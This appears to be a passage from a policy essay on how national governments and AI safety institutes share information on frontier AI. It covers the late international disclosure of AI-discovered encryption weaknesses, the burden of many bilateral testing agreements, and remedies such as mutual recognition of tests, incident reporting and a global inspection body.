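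Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but has not said publicly when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat. Whitehouse said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

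Everyone else could learn of it on 2 December, when three American agencies issued a public statement, which Matishak and Martin (2026) describe in *Feds*. Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, called for stronger encryption the next day. The Australian Signals Directorate also published its advice after the American statement, according to Information Age's *'Do not ignore this': AI giants issue encryption warning* (2026). It is unclear whether the German or Australian government was privately briefed beforehand.

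Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give the details. Briefing Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of internet traffic, was sensible because it can protect many foreign websites at once. It also means that an American business probably knew more than most of the world's governments.

If the conversations began as late as the last day of summer, a government that relied on public statements was about ten weeks behind Washington. The gap could be longer, or shorter if the important results came in the autumn, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

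Both companies have memoranda with Britain, but the NCSC credited the US government for the news. The companies may have told AISI something directly, though nobody has said so publicly. They consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when", which left a partner government with little say over either.

### Secrecy and the cost of learning late

The case for restricting this knowledge is unusually strong because replacing cryptography takes years, whereas a browser's maker can often repair a flaw within days and then publish the details. Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, so a method that leaked today could be useful to attackers for about four years. Sharing the method more widely would also make theft more likely, and VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials already fear that China could steal the work from the companies.

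Even the news that a weakness exists can help an attacker. Searching for a mathematical flaw takes a lot of computing power, and a rival is more willing to commit it after learning that two other teams have succeeded. Detailed advice may also offer clues. The NSA tells administrators to look for certain elliptic curves, a type of mathematics used in much of today's encryption, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). The agency's guidance does not name the affected algorithms, but a reader can guess them from this advice.

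Governments that learn late of a threat to their encryption can expose more secrets and waste money on equipment. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting such messages. A message is at risk if it has to stay secret for longer than its encryption will last. A foreign ministry that starts replacing its systems three months late sends three more months of at-risk messages, and may also spend those months buying equipment that it will soon have to replace.

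The other drawback is that a government without a briefing has to take the NSA's word that the discovery is valid. The NCSC could tell the public that it was, presumably because it had seen enough to judge. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could gain if some governments kept weak encryption a little longer. There is no evidence that this affected the timing of its warning, which it published to the world sooner than the companies expected, but a suspicious government would have no way to check.

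Both drawbacks were probably modest here, because any government could have followed the existing public post-quantum standards without knowing about the new weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to have a refined plan by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than a month after the announcement, but it continues advice the directorate had given for years.

Keeping the method secret seems clearly right, but once the NSA was confident of the findings, it could have told many more governments that the deadlines had become more urgent, without saying more. Whether it waited too long depends on dates that remain secret.

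The administration also asked the companies to pause this line of research, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls on such research would harm national security. The joint statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese developer found the same weaknesses, it would presumably tell the Chinese government first, and neither the US nor the UK government could count on a warning.

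### Sixty agreements

If each of six developers made a separate agreement with each of the network's ten institutes, they would need 60 agreements. If all six were American, six of those would be with their home government and 54 with foreign ones. An eleventh institute would add six agreements, and a seventh developer would add ten.

The institutes would also need terms for sharing results with each other. Ten institutes form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), which brings the total to 105 agreements. A single agreement among all 16 parties could replace these, but it would probably take much longer to negotiate and contain weaker promises.

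The repeated testing would be a greater burden than the paperwork. If each developer released three frontier models a year and every institute tested each one, the institutes would run 180 tests a year. If each institute wanted a week of the engineers' full attention before a launch, ten institutes testing in turn would take ten weeks. No developer would wait that long, so it would choose a few institutes and turn down the rest.

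Test results might not be comparable, as the first scores in the 2024 joint test showed. If ten teams tested slightly different versions of an unreleased model, a developer could quote the most reassuring result. It could also cite its weakest agreement whenever a new government asked for a stronger one.

One argument for overlapping tests is that they catch more errors. If each institute has a 40% chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that two institutes both miss it is 0.4² = 16%, and the chance that three do is 0.4³ = 6.4%. In 2025, American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in work separate from the British testing of the same product. The discrepancy in the 2024 scores was discovered only because more than one team had run the test.

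Institutes that use the same software and the same list of known attacks tend to miss the same problems, so a second team is most useful when it tests differently. For example, a Singaporean team testing in Tamil may find more new problems than a third team repeating AISI's English tests.

Each copy of an unprotected model also creates a risk of theft. If, for illustration, each institute has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a year, three institutes together have about a 3% chance of losing at least one, and ten have nearly a 10% chance. After about three full tests, each additional test adds little safety but still increases the risk of theft. It therefore makes sense for a few institutes to test the unprotected model and for the rest to test specific languages and uses on safer versions. The main difficulty is getting the other institutes to trust those that test the unprotected model.

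### Remedies and what they need from Washington and Beijing

Mutual recognition would address this. One or two institutes would test each model and the others would accept the results, much as some medicines regulators accept each other's factory inspections. This would cut the 180 annual tests in the example to 18 or 36. The institutes would need common methods, which the network has started to write, and occasional rechecks to catch mistakes by the lead tester that the others would otherwise accept. The US government would have to let its testers share results on unreleased models, although its testing centre has stopped publishing even its ordinary performance reports. The Chinese government would have to let a recognised institute examine Chinese models before release, or persuade other countries to accept its own testers' work. Foreign institutes could at least recheck a Chinese result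 once the model's weights were public.

Shared incident notification is easier to arrange than shared testing, because nobody has to hand over a model. A developer would send the same standard report to a contact in every member country at the same time. This would help countries that have no testers, provided the report reached someone ready to act rather than a public inbox like the one that received OpenAI's email in Australia. The United States would have to accept that foreign governments might hear of an American company's failure as soon as it did. It would surely insist on an exception for something like the cryptographic findings, so the scheme would need at least two levels, with practical advice for every member and technical details for a few. China would have to require its developers to report, and would have to trust that the United States was doing the same. Both governments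 would probably report accidents more readily than weaknesses they could use against each other.

A guarantee of access from a developer's home government would mainly help countries that already have good testers, and would do nothing directly for countries without a safety institute. The United States could exempt named institutes from any future export order on AI models and promise that its own review would leave them a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to test models before launch. The guarantee would have to cover the NSA and the White House as well as the Commerce Department, because something other than export law interrupted Britain's access in September. The United States would give up some freedom to act in an emergency, and a later president could withdraw the promise. China would have to make a similar promise for Chinese developers, and there is little sign that any foreign institute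 has asked for one.

An allied public-private partnership would go much further. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies train the most advanced models together at heavily secured facilities. They would start with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, and later bring in the remaining projects. Allied governments would then be partners in developing the models and would not have to ask for access at the end. The United States would have to share control of a technology that it currently treats as its own, and the companies would have to merge competing projects. China would be excluded at first, since the proposal leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase. It might well respond with a rival project, and countries allied with neither side would still depend on what the two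 blocs chose to tell them.

Singapore's prime minister has called for an independent global body, the only one of these remedies that could in principle serve every country. Belfield describes one version, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would promote research and shared benefits, and check that countries regulate their developers properly. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced AI chips. This threat could be effective because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the plan could take decades and assumes that AI progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power.

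This would require the United States to admit foreign inspectors to American companies and, if China passed the check, to sell it the most advanced chips. President Trump's remark about "globalist" organisations suggests that he would refuse to admit the inspectors. China would have to admit inspectors too, and its chip supply would depend on their findings. It would have less reason to agree if Chinese manufacturers learned to make equally good chips.

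Finke studies a more demanding agreement, in which NATO members and China limit the computing power used to train AI, but the analysis of what states want also applies to a global body. Governments are more likely to sign if they can leave when their view of the risks changes. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so the other members would have time to react. States accepted nuclear inspectors because they greatly feared nuclear war. Washington and Beijing would probably need a comparable fear of AI before they accepted AI inspectors.

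A global body could start without inspectors and relay the warnings it receives to all its members. This would require much less of Washington and Beijing than inspections would, and it would give the 158 countries outside the network a regular source of information. But on matters like the cryptographic weaknesses, the body would have only the information that Washington or Beijing chose to share.
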